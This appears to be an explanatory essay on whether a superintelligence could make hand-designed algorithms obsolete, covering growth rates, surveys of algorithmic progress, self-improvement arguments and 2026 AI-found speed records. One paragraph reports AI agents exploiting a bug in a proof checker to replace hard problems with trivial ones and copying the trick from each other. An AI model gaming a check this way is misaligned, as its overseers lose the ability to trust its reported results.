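# Can a superintelligence render existing algorithms obsolete, and what would that require?

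## What would it mean for an algorithm to become obsolete?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that solves every instance of a stated problem. Long division is one, and so is the method navigation software uses to find the quickest route between two addresses. Computers depend on many such procedures. People designed nearly all of them, and many are decades old.

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines it more strictly, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. If such a system could also improve its own design, it might replace the algorithms that people have designed, in every field or only in some. The idea became less speculative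 in autumn 2026, when AI systems broke long-standing speed records for several classic problems. Whether a broken record makes the old algorithm obsolete depends on what "obsolete" means. The word has at least four meanings, and in practice an algorithm can be obsolete in one sense but not in another.

### Problems, steps and growth rates

Computer scientists use "problem" in a narrow sense. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) defines a problem as a relation between a set of inputs and a set of outputs, and an algorithm as a finite sequence of instructions that solves a problem. Adding two integers is a problem in this sense, but generating an image with a given texture is not, or at least not exactly, because there is no agreed test for whether the output is correct.

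Computer scientists compare algorithms for the same problem by counting the steps each takes as a function of the input size, n. By convention, they keep only the fastest-growing term and ignore constant factors, so an algorithm that takes (n² − n)/2 steps has an asymptotic running time of O(n²). Asymptotic running time describes how the number of steps grows as the input grows.

Growth rates matter because inputs are large. For a list of one million items, a method that needs n² steps takes 10¹² steps, while one that needs n log₂ n takes about 20 million. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the first method takes about 17 minutes and the second takes a fiftieth of a second. For a billion items, the times are roughly 32 years and 30 seconds.

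The notation leaves out a good deal, including constant factors, memory use and hardware. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, warns that constant factors can reverse the order of two algorithms in practice. If the second method above carried a constant of 100,000, it would need 2 × 10¹² steps for the million items, more than the first method. Rome and colleagues write that for many problems, fetching data from memory dominates both running time and energy use, yet only 14% of the papers that introduced the algorithms in their survey analysed memory use. Hardware matters because a processor reads data quickly from a small nearby store called the cache and slowly from elsewhere, so two algorithms with the same step count can run at quite different speeds.

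A lower bound limits how much algorithms can improve, because it is a proof that every algorithm of a stated kind needs at least a certain number of steps. *O-notation in algorithm analysis* (2013) formally defines an algorithm as optimal when its number of steps matches the greatest lower bound for the problem. Under this definition, some problems have no optimal algorithm. Sorting by comparing items has a lower bound of order n log n. Merge sort, a standard textbook method, attains this bound, so no comparison-based method can have a better growth rate, even if a superintelligence designs it.

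### Four senses of "obsolete"

An algorithm might be obsolete because:

1. a newer algorithm has a lower asymptotic running time;
2. a newer algorithm finishes sooner on the inputs people really have, on the machines they really own;
3. people have stopped using it;
4. nobody needs a separate algorithm for the problem any more, because a general AI system answers directly.

Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959, shows how far these can diverge. It finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other point. It keeps a frontier of points that it has reached but not yet settled, and repeatedly settles the one nearest the start. Picking the nearest point each time amounts to sorting the points by distance, which is why the best version takes O(m + n log n) steps on a network of n points and m links. Most researchers believed that no algorithm could avoid the time this sorting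 takes.

Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*, proved them wrong with an algorithm that finds all the distances without putting the points in order. When the frontier gets too big, the algorithm runs a few rounds of quick updates along the links, which settles every point that lies only a few links away. It then needs to keep only the frontier points that lie on the shortest routes to many others. The running time falls to O(m log^(2/3) n), which beats Dijkstra on sparse networks, where m is not much larger than n. Gholami and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost*, list two even faster bounds for sparse directed networks and prove a bound of O(m + n log log log n) for undirected ones, with AI models assisting on some of the proofs.

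So Dijkstra's algorithm is obsolete in asymptotic running time, unless the points must also be listed in order of distance. Duan and colleagues note that other researchers had already proved it optimal for that version of the problem.

On real machines, however, Dijkstra's algorithm was typically three to four times faster than the new one. Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025) report this in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, after writing the new algorithm in C++ and testing both on random networks, grids and US road maps. On the full US road network, which has about 23 million points, Dijkstra's took around 4 seconds and the new algorithm took around 19.

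Like many algorithms that set theoretical records, the new algorithm has an advantage that its larger constant factor outweighs in practice. The advantage is a factor of log^(1/3) n, which grows extremely slowly and is only about 2.9 for 23 million points. Its constant factor on road networks is about ten times Dijkstra's. The new algorithm is faster only when the cube root of log₂ n exceeds that ratio, which puts the crossover near 10³⁰¹ points. Even the most favourable estimate by Castro and colleagues is 10⁶⁷. Computer scientists call an algorithm that is faster only on inputs too large ever to occur a galactic algorithm. But these estimates are very sensitive to the constant. If better engineering cut the ratio from ten to two, the crossover would drop to 256 points. The experiments are therefore strong evidence about existing code but much weaker evidence about future implementations.

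An algorithm can also be beaten on real machines by one with the same growth rate. Median of Medians, published in 1973, finds the k-th smallest number in a list in O(n) steps. QuickselectAdaptive, published in 2017, also takes O(n) steps, but it is about ten times faster in benchmarks that Castro and colleagues cite. A programmer would switch to the newer method, though a theorist would record no progress because the growth rate is unchanged.

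An algorithm can stay in use after another has surpassed it in theory. The Lightning Network, a system for making Bitcoin payments through chains of intermediaries, has to find cheap routes through a sparse network, and the 2025 algorithm has a better bound than Dijkstra's on sparse networks. Valko, Paranjpe and Marx Gómez (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of BMSSP and Dijkstra's Algorithm for the Lightning Network*, tested both algorithms on five snapshots of the network. Even in its better cases, the newer one took nearly twice as long. Most Lightning software still routes payments with variants of Dijkstra's algorithm. These variants use a priority queue, a data structure that keeps the nearest point at hand, which Donald Johnson used in 1977 to speed up the algorithm. The earliest form, which took O(n²) steps, has dropped out of use there.

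A general system might also replace an algorithm by answering directly. Suppose a dispatcher gives a trained model (a neural network whose behaviour is learned from data) a list of delivery stops, asks for a short round trip and drives the route it returns. If the model produced the route without writing or calling a routing program, the dispatcher has not used a routing algorithm at all, but loses the guarantee that one can provide on the route's length. For this problem, known as the Traveling Salesman Problem, one algorithm runs in cubic time and always finds a tour no more than 1.5 times the length of the best one. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, point out that a network of a given size performs a fixed number of calculations, or some multiple of that number if it reasons at length. It can therefore only approximate problems whose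 exact solution takes ever more steps as the input grows. Because so few textbook problems have good approximate algorithms, they suspect that the network's approximations will be less robust than the algorithms they replace, but they did not test any AI system.

### The record before AI

People were making each other's algorithms obsolete long before AI took part, and that record is the baseline for any claim about superintelligence. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) provide the broadest measurement of it. They gathered 57 textbooks from 11 subfields of computing, roughly one per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, and used the chapters and headings to identify the problems that mattered. This gave them 113 algorithm families, each a set of algorithms that solve the same problem. They traced the history of these families through more than 1,100 research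 papers, and counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case asymptotic running time.

To turn these histories into rates, they fixed an input size, divided the steps the old algorithm needs by the steps the new one needs, and spread the gain over the t years in between:

yearly improvement = (old steps ÷ new steps)^(1/t) − 1

One example is the problem of finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 the known method took O(n³) steps. By 1982, after three improvements, Joseph Kadane had one that took O(n). For a list of a million numbers, that cut the number of steps by a factor of about a trillion. Nobody has improved the running time since, because Kadane's algorithm is optimal.

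Just under half of algorithm families showed little or no improvement, even for large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of these fast-improving families began with an exponential-time algorithm, in which the work multiplies with each added item. Someone later found a polynomial-time algorithm, with a running time such as n² or n³, which is a bigger improvement than any advance in hardware can provide.

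For the comparison with hardware, Sherry and Thompson used the growth of a standard processor benchmark between 1978 and 2017. The outcome depends heavily on input size:

| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion items.

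The shortest-path example gives some reason to distrust these figures, since they all ignore constant factors. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual number of steps, constants included, for the first and latest algorithms in 65% of the families, and found almost no systematic growth in the constants. They name as an exception the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for multiplying matrices and its successors, which as far as they know nobody has ever implemented. They also concede that the families they could not reconstruct may be worse. And a count of steps in pseudocode leaves out the awkward memory access that, according to Castro and colleagues, slows the 2025 shortest-path algorithm. The survey is therefore good evidence about asymptotic running time but only partial evidence about real machines, and it did not cover which algorithms people use.

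It also covers only exact algorithms. In a slightly larger set of 118 problems, Li and colleagues found that accepting a small error had brought substantial gains for about a fifth of them. Improvements in memory use have been rarer. Rome and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the same families had seen no asymptotic improvement in memory use since the first algorithm.

Progress has also slowed. In the 1970s people improved 34% of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson consider several explanations, among them that some algorithms were already optimal and that researchers had used up the easy ideas. The difference between these two matters for a superintelligence, which could find algorithms that are merely hard to find but could not beat a proven lower bound. To see which explanation fits, Liu (2021) collected the known lower bounds for the same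 families in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*. Over three-quarters of the problems were already very close to optimal, according to the abstract on the *Research* page of Algorithm Wiki, a public database built from these surveys. Estimates of the share that is exactly optimal are lower. Rome and colleagues give 64% and Li and colleagues give around half, though both cite the same line of work. Even on the lowest figure, the growth rate cannot be improved for about half of the textbook problems, though faster programs may still be possible, as the tenfold gain in finding the k-th smallest number shows.

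## How does the self-improvement argument run, and what does it assume?

People have improved algorithms one idea at a time, with years or decades between advances. According to the self-improvement argument, an AI system could improve them much faster because it could also improve itself.

### Good's argument

The statistician Good (1965) gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, though *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would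 never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit this condition, but an excerpt on the e-book service Bookmate includes it.

The first step of Good's argument follows from his definition. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity surpasses them at designing machines, so it can design a better machine than people can. The definition does not imply that the next machine will improve on it by as much, or that the one after that will improve at all. Good says an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he does not argue for these later improvements.

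Good also thought people would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine from vast artificial neural circuitry, in imitation of the brain. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, which he expected to work in new ways, though he declined to guess on what principles. So in Good's picture, the first human designs to become obsolete are those of the AI systems themselves.

### Chalmers's premises

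The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the passage into an argument with separate premises, so that an opponent has to say which one is false. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

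1. People will eventually build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning events such as wars, bans or a loss of interest that stop capable systems or people from using their abilities. Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others.

The case for the second premise is that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because people can't produce a genius by getting better at reproducing. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

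The third premise contains Good's intelligence explosion. If one system is more intelligent than its creator by some ratio, and every system builds a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio, the line eventually reaches superintelligence. This step assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

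The total gain in intelligence depends heavily on this thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But Chalmers also describes a case in which the gains halve, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, and the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but still finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability between people can make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing helped to give the world the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This intuition rests on one famous case, and nobody had measured the relationship for machines when Chalmers wrote. The argument also needs less than the full thesis, because the proportion has to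 hold only for one type of system and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. This version requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, where people can build systems that program better than they do and those systems can build still better programmers. It also requires a link between that capacity and others people care about, such as scientific skill. The link can be indirect, as when a system that is brilliant at programming but poor at chemistry can build another system that is good at chemistry.

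### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the same issue as one of investment. An AI system uses mental work to improve its hardware or algorithms, and the improvements let it do more mental work. The outcome depends on how much mental work each round of improvement adds relative to the work put into it.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nuclear chain reaction, while stressing that the comparison proves nothing about AI. In a pile of uranium, each neutron that splits an atom releases further neutrons, and the factor k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. Above one, it grows exponentially. For self-improvement, this gives three cases:

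- **k below one ("fizzle").** Each improvement leads to a smaller one. Yudkowsky's example is a system whose return is only the logarithm of the work it puts in. With logarithms to base 2, a million units of work return about 20 units of improvement. Adding those 20 to the next round raises the return by about 0.00003.
- **k slightly above one ("combustion").** Growth speeds up gradually as AI systems take over more of the world's mental work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
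- **k well above one ("explosion").** A system improves its own software, or gets access to more computers, and quickly pulls away from everyone else.

Self-improvement that fizzles out can still produce large gains. If each improvement leads to another 0.9 times its size, the total comes to ten times the first improvement. With a ratio of 0.5, the total is only twice the first improvement.

The delay between rounds matters as much as the multiplication factor, k. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Its output grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that improves by rewriting its software would complete each round much faster than one that has to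 wait for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky expects high returns and argues partly from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take evolution ten times as long as the previous large step, so improving a mind may not get drastically harder as the mind improves. Yudkowsky calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection works quite differently from an engineer. Chess gives some support to the opposite view. Each fixed gain in a given program's playing strength requires multiplying its computing power, though better algorithms have also brought large gains.

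Yudkowsky also argues that Good assumed more than necessary. Natural selection cannot write a computer science paper, yet it produced human intelligence. An AI system might therefore start an intelligence explosion once it is good enough at computer science, even if it is poor at persuading people or running a company. This makes the starting point easier to reach, but it makes claims about every field harder to support. Good's machine is better than people at everything by definition, whereas a system that is good only at computer science would still have to acquire other skills or build systems that have them.

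### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Plenty of software already changes itself, and most of it has nothing to do with an explosion. Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels.

Self-modification changes a program's code without making it better. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves this way, so that detection software will not recognise them.

Self-improvement makes a program better at its task without changing its basic method. A genetic algorithm, for example, repeatedly varies a set of candidate solutions and keeps the best ones. It can tune a program's settings very well but is unlikely to produce a fundamentally more capable method. Gains usually come quickly at first and then stop.

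Recursive self-improvement makes a system, or its successors, better at making further improvements. According to Yampolskiy, only this level of self-improvement could repeatedly replace the original algorithm with a completely different one. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count as recursive self-improvement, but buying more memory would not, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself.

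Applying a program to itself is not enough either. An optimising compiler rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Yampolskiy writes that if someone ran one on its own code, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it would probably stop changing. The compiler gets faster, but it has no more ways to speed up code than it had before.

Yampolskiy says that a truly recursive system would not face diminishing returns. That is better read as a hypothesis than as part of the definition, since Chalmers and Yudkowsky are trying to work out whether returns diminish.

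In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example. By 2026 Genewein and colleagues thought weak forms of the loop were arguably already under way, with people still involved, as AI systems help to write research code, tune training runs and design chips. In their version of the argument, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. They describe three ways the loop could work. AI systems could write better code and designs for their successors. They could produce proofs, tools and other data from which the next generation learns. Or groups of them could divide up the work and use what they save to form larger and more specialised groups.

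Genewein and colleagues write that progress from self-improvement could explode, taper out fairly quickly or do anything in between, and that there is no historical precedent on which to base a forecast. They call sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, a strong assumption, and cite the philosopher David Thorstad on this point. They hope researchers will find "recursive improvement scaling laws" that predict from early measurements when the gains would level off.

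### From better machines to replaced algorithms

Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky argue about how intelligent machines could become. Others draw wider conclusions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for instance, argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. To conclude that AI would replace hand-designed algorithms across fields, the argument has to run roughly as follows:

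1. An AI system redesigns itself, and the new version is better at redesigning AI systems.
2. The cycle repeats until the system is far better than people at designing AI.
3. The system is then also far better than people at designing algorithms for other fields.
4. In each field, it finds an algorithm that beats the one people designed.
5. People confirm that the new algorithm is better and switch to it.

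This argument rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | Steps that need it |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms exist | 1 and 2 (inside the AI system), 4 (in other fields) |
| Improvement does not fade as it proceeds | 2 |
| Skill at redesigning oneself carries over to other fields | 3 |
| People or machines can check the results | 1 and 2 (each new system), 5 (each new algorithm) |
| Compute, data and adoption follow | 1 and 2 (compute and data), 5 (adoption) |

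Whether better algorithms exist depends on the problem. Yampolskiy gives checkers as an example of a problem with no room for improvement, because people have solved it completely. About half of textbook problems already have an algorithm with the best possible growth rate, though not necessarily the fastest program. The algorithms that train AI systems have had far more room for improvement. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation needed to match a landmark image-recognition result from 2012 has since fallen about threefold a year. That supports the first two steps of the argument, but it is not evidence that other fields have as much room to improve.

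The history of AI gives little support to the assumption that improvement does not taper off. Hall (2007) points out in *Self-improving AI* that people might build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build another, even if neither could improve without limit. Many researchers went further and called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". For decades, they had watched learning programs make progress and then stall, including AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the kind of learning they wanted.

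Hall still sides with the optimists, arguing that individual scientists have limits but science as a whole has no obvious ceiling, and that a machine with human-level intelligence could imitate a whole scientific community. This reasonably answers the claim that self-improvement must stall at some fixed level. It is less helpful on speed, since mature fields tend to need more researchers to keep up the same pace. But the argument only requires improvement to last until the system is much better than people at designing algorithms.

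Chalmers's second version assumes that skill at redesigning AI systems carries over to other skills people care about, which here means designing algorithms in other fields. There is some reason to expect this, because redesigning an AI system largely means designing algorithms. But a good algorithm for scheduling hospital staff also depends on facts about hospitals, which a system would not learn by studying its own code. Sceptics such as Hanson and the AI researcher François Chollet doubt that gains in one area would spread so widely.

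Improvements are easier to check in algorithms than in AI systems. For a sorting program, a simple test can confirm that the output contains the same items in the right order, and a timer can measure how long the program took. A guarantee for every possible input requires a proof, but the goal is clear. There is no such test for whether one AI system is more intelligent than another. Yampolskiy asks how one would rank two systems when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and warns that small errors could build up unnoticed from one generation to the next.

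AI systems can also exploit flaws in automatic checks. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no way to stop the cheating. In a self-improvement loop, a flaw like this could reward systems for cheating on the test. Genewein and colleagues think the lack of good enough tests is one of the most plausible reasons the loop might stall.

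The last assumption covers everything outside the design work. Even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for training runs, experiments and new chips. Chalmers thinks energy and money would probably last for many generations of AI+, and that people or the machines themselves are more likely to choose not to continue. Neither Good nor Chalmers needs to show that anyone would adopt a machine's inventions, because their conclusions concern only which machines will exist. An argument about obsolete algorithms does need to show adoption if "obsolete" means that people have stopped using the old algorithm.

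### When the argument fails but the conclusion holds

The algorithms people have designed could become obsolete even if an AI system cannot keep improving itself. The first two steps describe only one way to get a system that designs better algorithms than people do. Genewein and colleagues list three other routes to superintelligence: using more computing power and data, finding a new approach to AI, and combining many systems into a capable group. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence, even if no single one were a genius.

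Faster hardware alone could greatly increase the amount of intellectual work an AI does, without any change to its software. Hall calculates that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on equally expensive hardware would run 1,000 times as fast as a person and could produce a lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. That figure assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every year. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give, the speed-up would be about 58-fold, and a forty-year career would take around eight months.

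Algorithm design may not require human-level AI. In program search, an AI model proposes code, an automatic test scores it, and the search builds on the best versions. The model itself can stay the same throughout. Genewein and colleagues cite two such systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, as evidence that program search can discover new algorithms.

A system might improve itself as Good predicted and still be unable to beat some existing algorithms. For example, Kadane's algorithm finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, and its running time already grows as slowly as possible with the length of the list. A superintelligence might write a version that runs faster on a particular chip, but that version would probably still use Kadane's idea.

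## Have the speed records that AI systems broke in 2026 replaced the old algorithms?

Unlike Kadane's algorithm, many classic algorithms have not been proved optimal. Computer scientists thought these algorithms were close to the best possible mainly because decades of work had failed to beat them. They stated this belief as hardness hypotheses, which are unproved assumptions that certain problems have no algorithm much faster than the known one.

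In October 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI disproved three of the best-known hypotheses. OpenAI's results also included new speed records for multiplying matrices, multiplying whole numbers and computing Fourier transforms. The old algorithms for all these problems are now obsolete in asymptotic running time, but nobody has shown that any of the new ones is faster on inputs of realistic size.

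### Two problems that seemed stuck

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Checking every triple takes about n³ steps. The textbook method sorts the list first. Then, for each number, it moves two pointers inwards from the ends of the list to find a pair that cancels that number. It moves the left pointer if the total is below zero and the right one if the total is above zero. That makes n passes of at most n steps each, or O(n²). Many problems in geometry are at least as hard as 3SUM, such as deciding whether any three points in a set lie on one line.

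All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network. Dijkstra's algorithm finds these lengths from a single starting point. The classic method for all pairs takes each point in turn and checks, for every pair, whether a detour through that point would shorten the route. With n points and about n² pairs, this takes O(n³) steps.

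People had improved both methods only slightly. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reports earlier speedups by powers of log n for 3SUM and by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n for APSP. Nobody had lowered the exponents, 2 for 3SUM and 3 for APSP, and the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses held that this was impossible.

The evidence for these hypotheses was weaker than their popularity suggests. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, includes notes from two years earlier on why people believed the hypotheses. The main reason was that many people had tried to disprove them and failed. For each problem, researchers also knew of 15 to 20 others that would all have faster algorithms if it did, and no one had found a faster algorithm for any of them.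 Gasarch wanted stronger evidence, such as a theorem tying 3SUM to a whole class of problems, as one does for satisfiability, but doubted that it existed.

Researchers had built up these connections through reductions, which are methods for turning any instance of one problem into instances of another. If 3SUM reduces to some other problem, a fast algorithm for that problem gives a fast algorithm for 3SUM. For years people inferred that because 3SUM seemed hard, the other problem had to be hard too.

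### How Claude's algorithm works

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found an algorithm that solves 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) steps and APSP in O(n^2.9995) when the inputs are whole numbers that are not too large. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified the proof, strengthened it and explained it for other researchers. Claude also checked the main results in Lean, software that verifies every step of a formally written proof.

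The algorithm begins with reductions that people had already proved. Both problems reduce to Exact Triangle. In this problem, a network's points fall into three groups and each link has a number, and the task is to determine whether any triangle's numbers add up to zero. The next reduction removes the numbers by hashing, which here means replacing each number with its remainder after division by a prime. If three numbers add up to zero, their remainders add up to a multiple of the prime, so the remainders narrow down where a solution could be. The result is a problem about links without numbers.

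To picture this question, suppose there are N people on the left, N people on the right and a much smaller number of clubs, D. Given a list of pairs, each with one person from each side, the task is to find which pairs share a club.

The same task can be written as the multiplication of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The first table has a row for each person on the left and a column for each club. The second has a row for each club and a column for each person on the right. Both have a 1 for each membership and a 0 elsewhere. Their product is an N × N table that shows how many clubs each left-right pair shares. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call this a thin matrix product because D is much smaller than N, and they call the entries for the listed pairs "wanted".

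If the list has N²/√D pairs, one obvious method is to check each pair separately, which takes D steps per pair, or N²√D in all. The other is to compute the whole table with fast matrix multiplication, which takes slightly more than N² steps but spends most of them on entries that aren't on the list. Many researchers came to regard this problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Claude's algorithm needs only O(N²/D^0.063) operations, fewer than the number of entries in the table.

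It does this by removing work from a fast matrix multiplication, a method that needs fewer multiplications than the ordinary one. In 1969 Volker Strassen split each matrix into four blocks and found a way to multiply the matrices with seven block products instead of the usual eight. Each product multiplies sums of blocks, and adding and subtracting the products gives the answer. Each block product can then be computed the same way. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a method for thin matrices, based on an identity by Arnold Schönhage that uses ten multiplications.

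Claude's algorithm follows Coppersmith's method but skips any intermediate calculation that would contribute only to unwanted entries. Skipping such calculations would not help much with most methods of matrix multiplication, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried it without success on the better-known Coppersmith–Winograd identities. Schönhage's identity is sparse enough that it saves a significant amount of computation.

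Researchers had proven lower bounds of order n² for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, but only for algorithms restricted to certain simple operations. Claude's algorithm does not break these bounds, because it removes the numbers by hashing and then counts triangles with integer matrix multiplication, which those restrictions do not allow.

The old reductions extended the improvement to many other problems. One is tree edit distance, the minimum total weight of the edits needed to turn one branching structure into another, which people use to compare RNA molecules and XML documents. Another is APSP in networks of one-way links that all have the same length. Since 2002, the algorithm for that problem had improved only through faster matrix multiplication.

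### How close people had come

Vassilevska Williams had nearly reached the result herself. In 2019 she thought of skipping unneeded work inside a matrix multiplication algorithm to refute a different set of conjectures. She tried this on the Coppersmith–Winograd identities, but it failed. Her doctoral student Shyan Akmal tried a few more identities and wrote up the attempts, but the notes lay untouched from March 2023.

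After reading Claude's proof, she tested whether public models could have completed the work. She gave Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 the notes, Coppersmith's 1982 paper and the paper that posed the conjectures, and told them to combine the approach in the notes with an identity from Coppersmith. Both models refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. After a second prompt and another 30 to 45 minutes, each had a fast algorithm for the club problem, from which the 3SUM and APSP results follow by known reductions. Without the notes, neither model completed even the first step in three attempts.

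She concluded that her group could have reached the result with about another hour of Claude's time. That estimate may be a little low, because she ran the successful version only once on each model and chose Coppersmith's paper already knowing that it held the right identity. Anthropic's unreleased model presumably had no access to the private notes, so it did more than the public models could. Even so, people already had the idea and lacked only one more identity to try with it. Finding that identity is some way from demonstrating an intellect that far exceeds the best humans.

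### OpenAI's matrix multiplication bound

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Strassen's method lowers the exponent to about 2.81, and by 2026 researchers had reduced it to 2.371177. Their most recent reduction was less than 0.0002. OpenAI then proved an upper bound of 9/4, or 2.25, a reduction roughly 750 times as large.

OpenAI's proof improved the bound by showing that matrix multiplication methods with exponent 9/4 exist, but it did not construct one. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit algorithm on 27 October. Three days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave another, which uses only integer arithmetic.

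Pass begins with a trick for multiplying polynomials, which are expressions such as 3 + 2z + z². Suppose a program has to multiply one short polynomial, A, by eleven others, P₁ to P₁₁. It multiplies A by the ten differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, instead of by each polynomial separately. The factor z shifts a polynomial along by one place. When the program shifts the ten results by the right amounts and adds them up, everything in the middle cancels, leaving A·P₁ at one end and −A·P₁₁ at the other. The program can then work out the other nine products one after another. The gap of zeros between the two ends has room for the middle part of one further product, so ten multiplications give twelve results, though the inputs are slightly longer.

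Pass applies this trick across many variables and over many rounds, until it becomes a scheme like Strassen's, in which a smaller number of block products does the work of a larger one. With c multiplications in the basic trick, the method reaches any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, which already beats the old record. As c grows it approaches 9/4.

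Pass nevertheless calls the algorithm "galactic", because its constant factors are enormous. Ignoring those constants, its lower exponent makes it faster than the old record holder by a factor of n^0.121, or about three for matrices with 10,000 rows. If the new method's constant is more than three times the old one's, the new method is slower at that size. The old record holder wasn't a practical tool either. It belongs to the Coppersmith–Winograd line of algorithms, which nobody had ever implemented as far as Sherry and Thompson knew in 2021. The new algorithm has therefore replaced another galactic algorithm, not the methods that programmers use.

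### Multiplication, Fourier transforms and satisfiability

Two of OpenAI's other results beat the previous records by tiny margins. The best known algorithms for multiplying two n-digit numbers and for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies, both took O(n log n) steps. OpenAI lowered the power of log n from 1 to 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵ for multiplication and to 1 − 10⁻¹³ for the Fourier transform. For numbers with a billion digits, the new multiplication bound is lower by about one step in 2 × 10⁵⁴. The whole calculation takes only about 30 billion steps if constants are ignored, so the improvement saves nothing in practice.

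The third hypothesis to fall concerned satisfiability. An instance is a logical formula with n variables, each of which can be true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. In the version called 3SAT, the formula is a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3SAT always needs a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to n. In late October OpenAI disproved it with an algorithm that takes

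2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent still grows with n, but a little more slowly than n itself. This does not settle the famous question of whether P equals NP, since the running time is still far above any polynomial such as n² or n¹⁰⁰.

Gasarch said, "Three of my favorite hardness assumptions had a bad month", and suggested weaker ones to replace them. For 3SUM, the new conjecture would be that no algorithm has a running-time exponent below 1.5, and for APSP, that none has one below 2.5.

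### How quickly others improved the new bounds

Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks these records, dates the breakthroughs to 6 October 2026. Less than a week later, several of the new bounds were already out of date:

| Problem | Before | AI result | By 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | n^1.962 |
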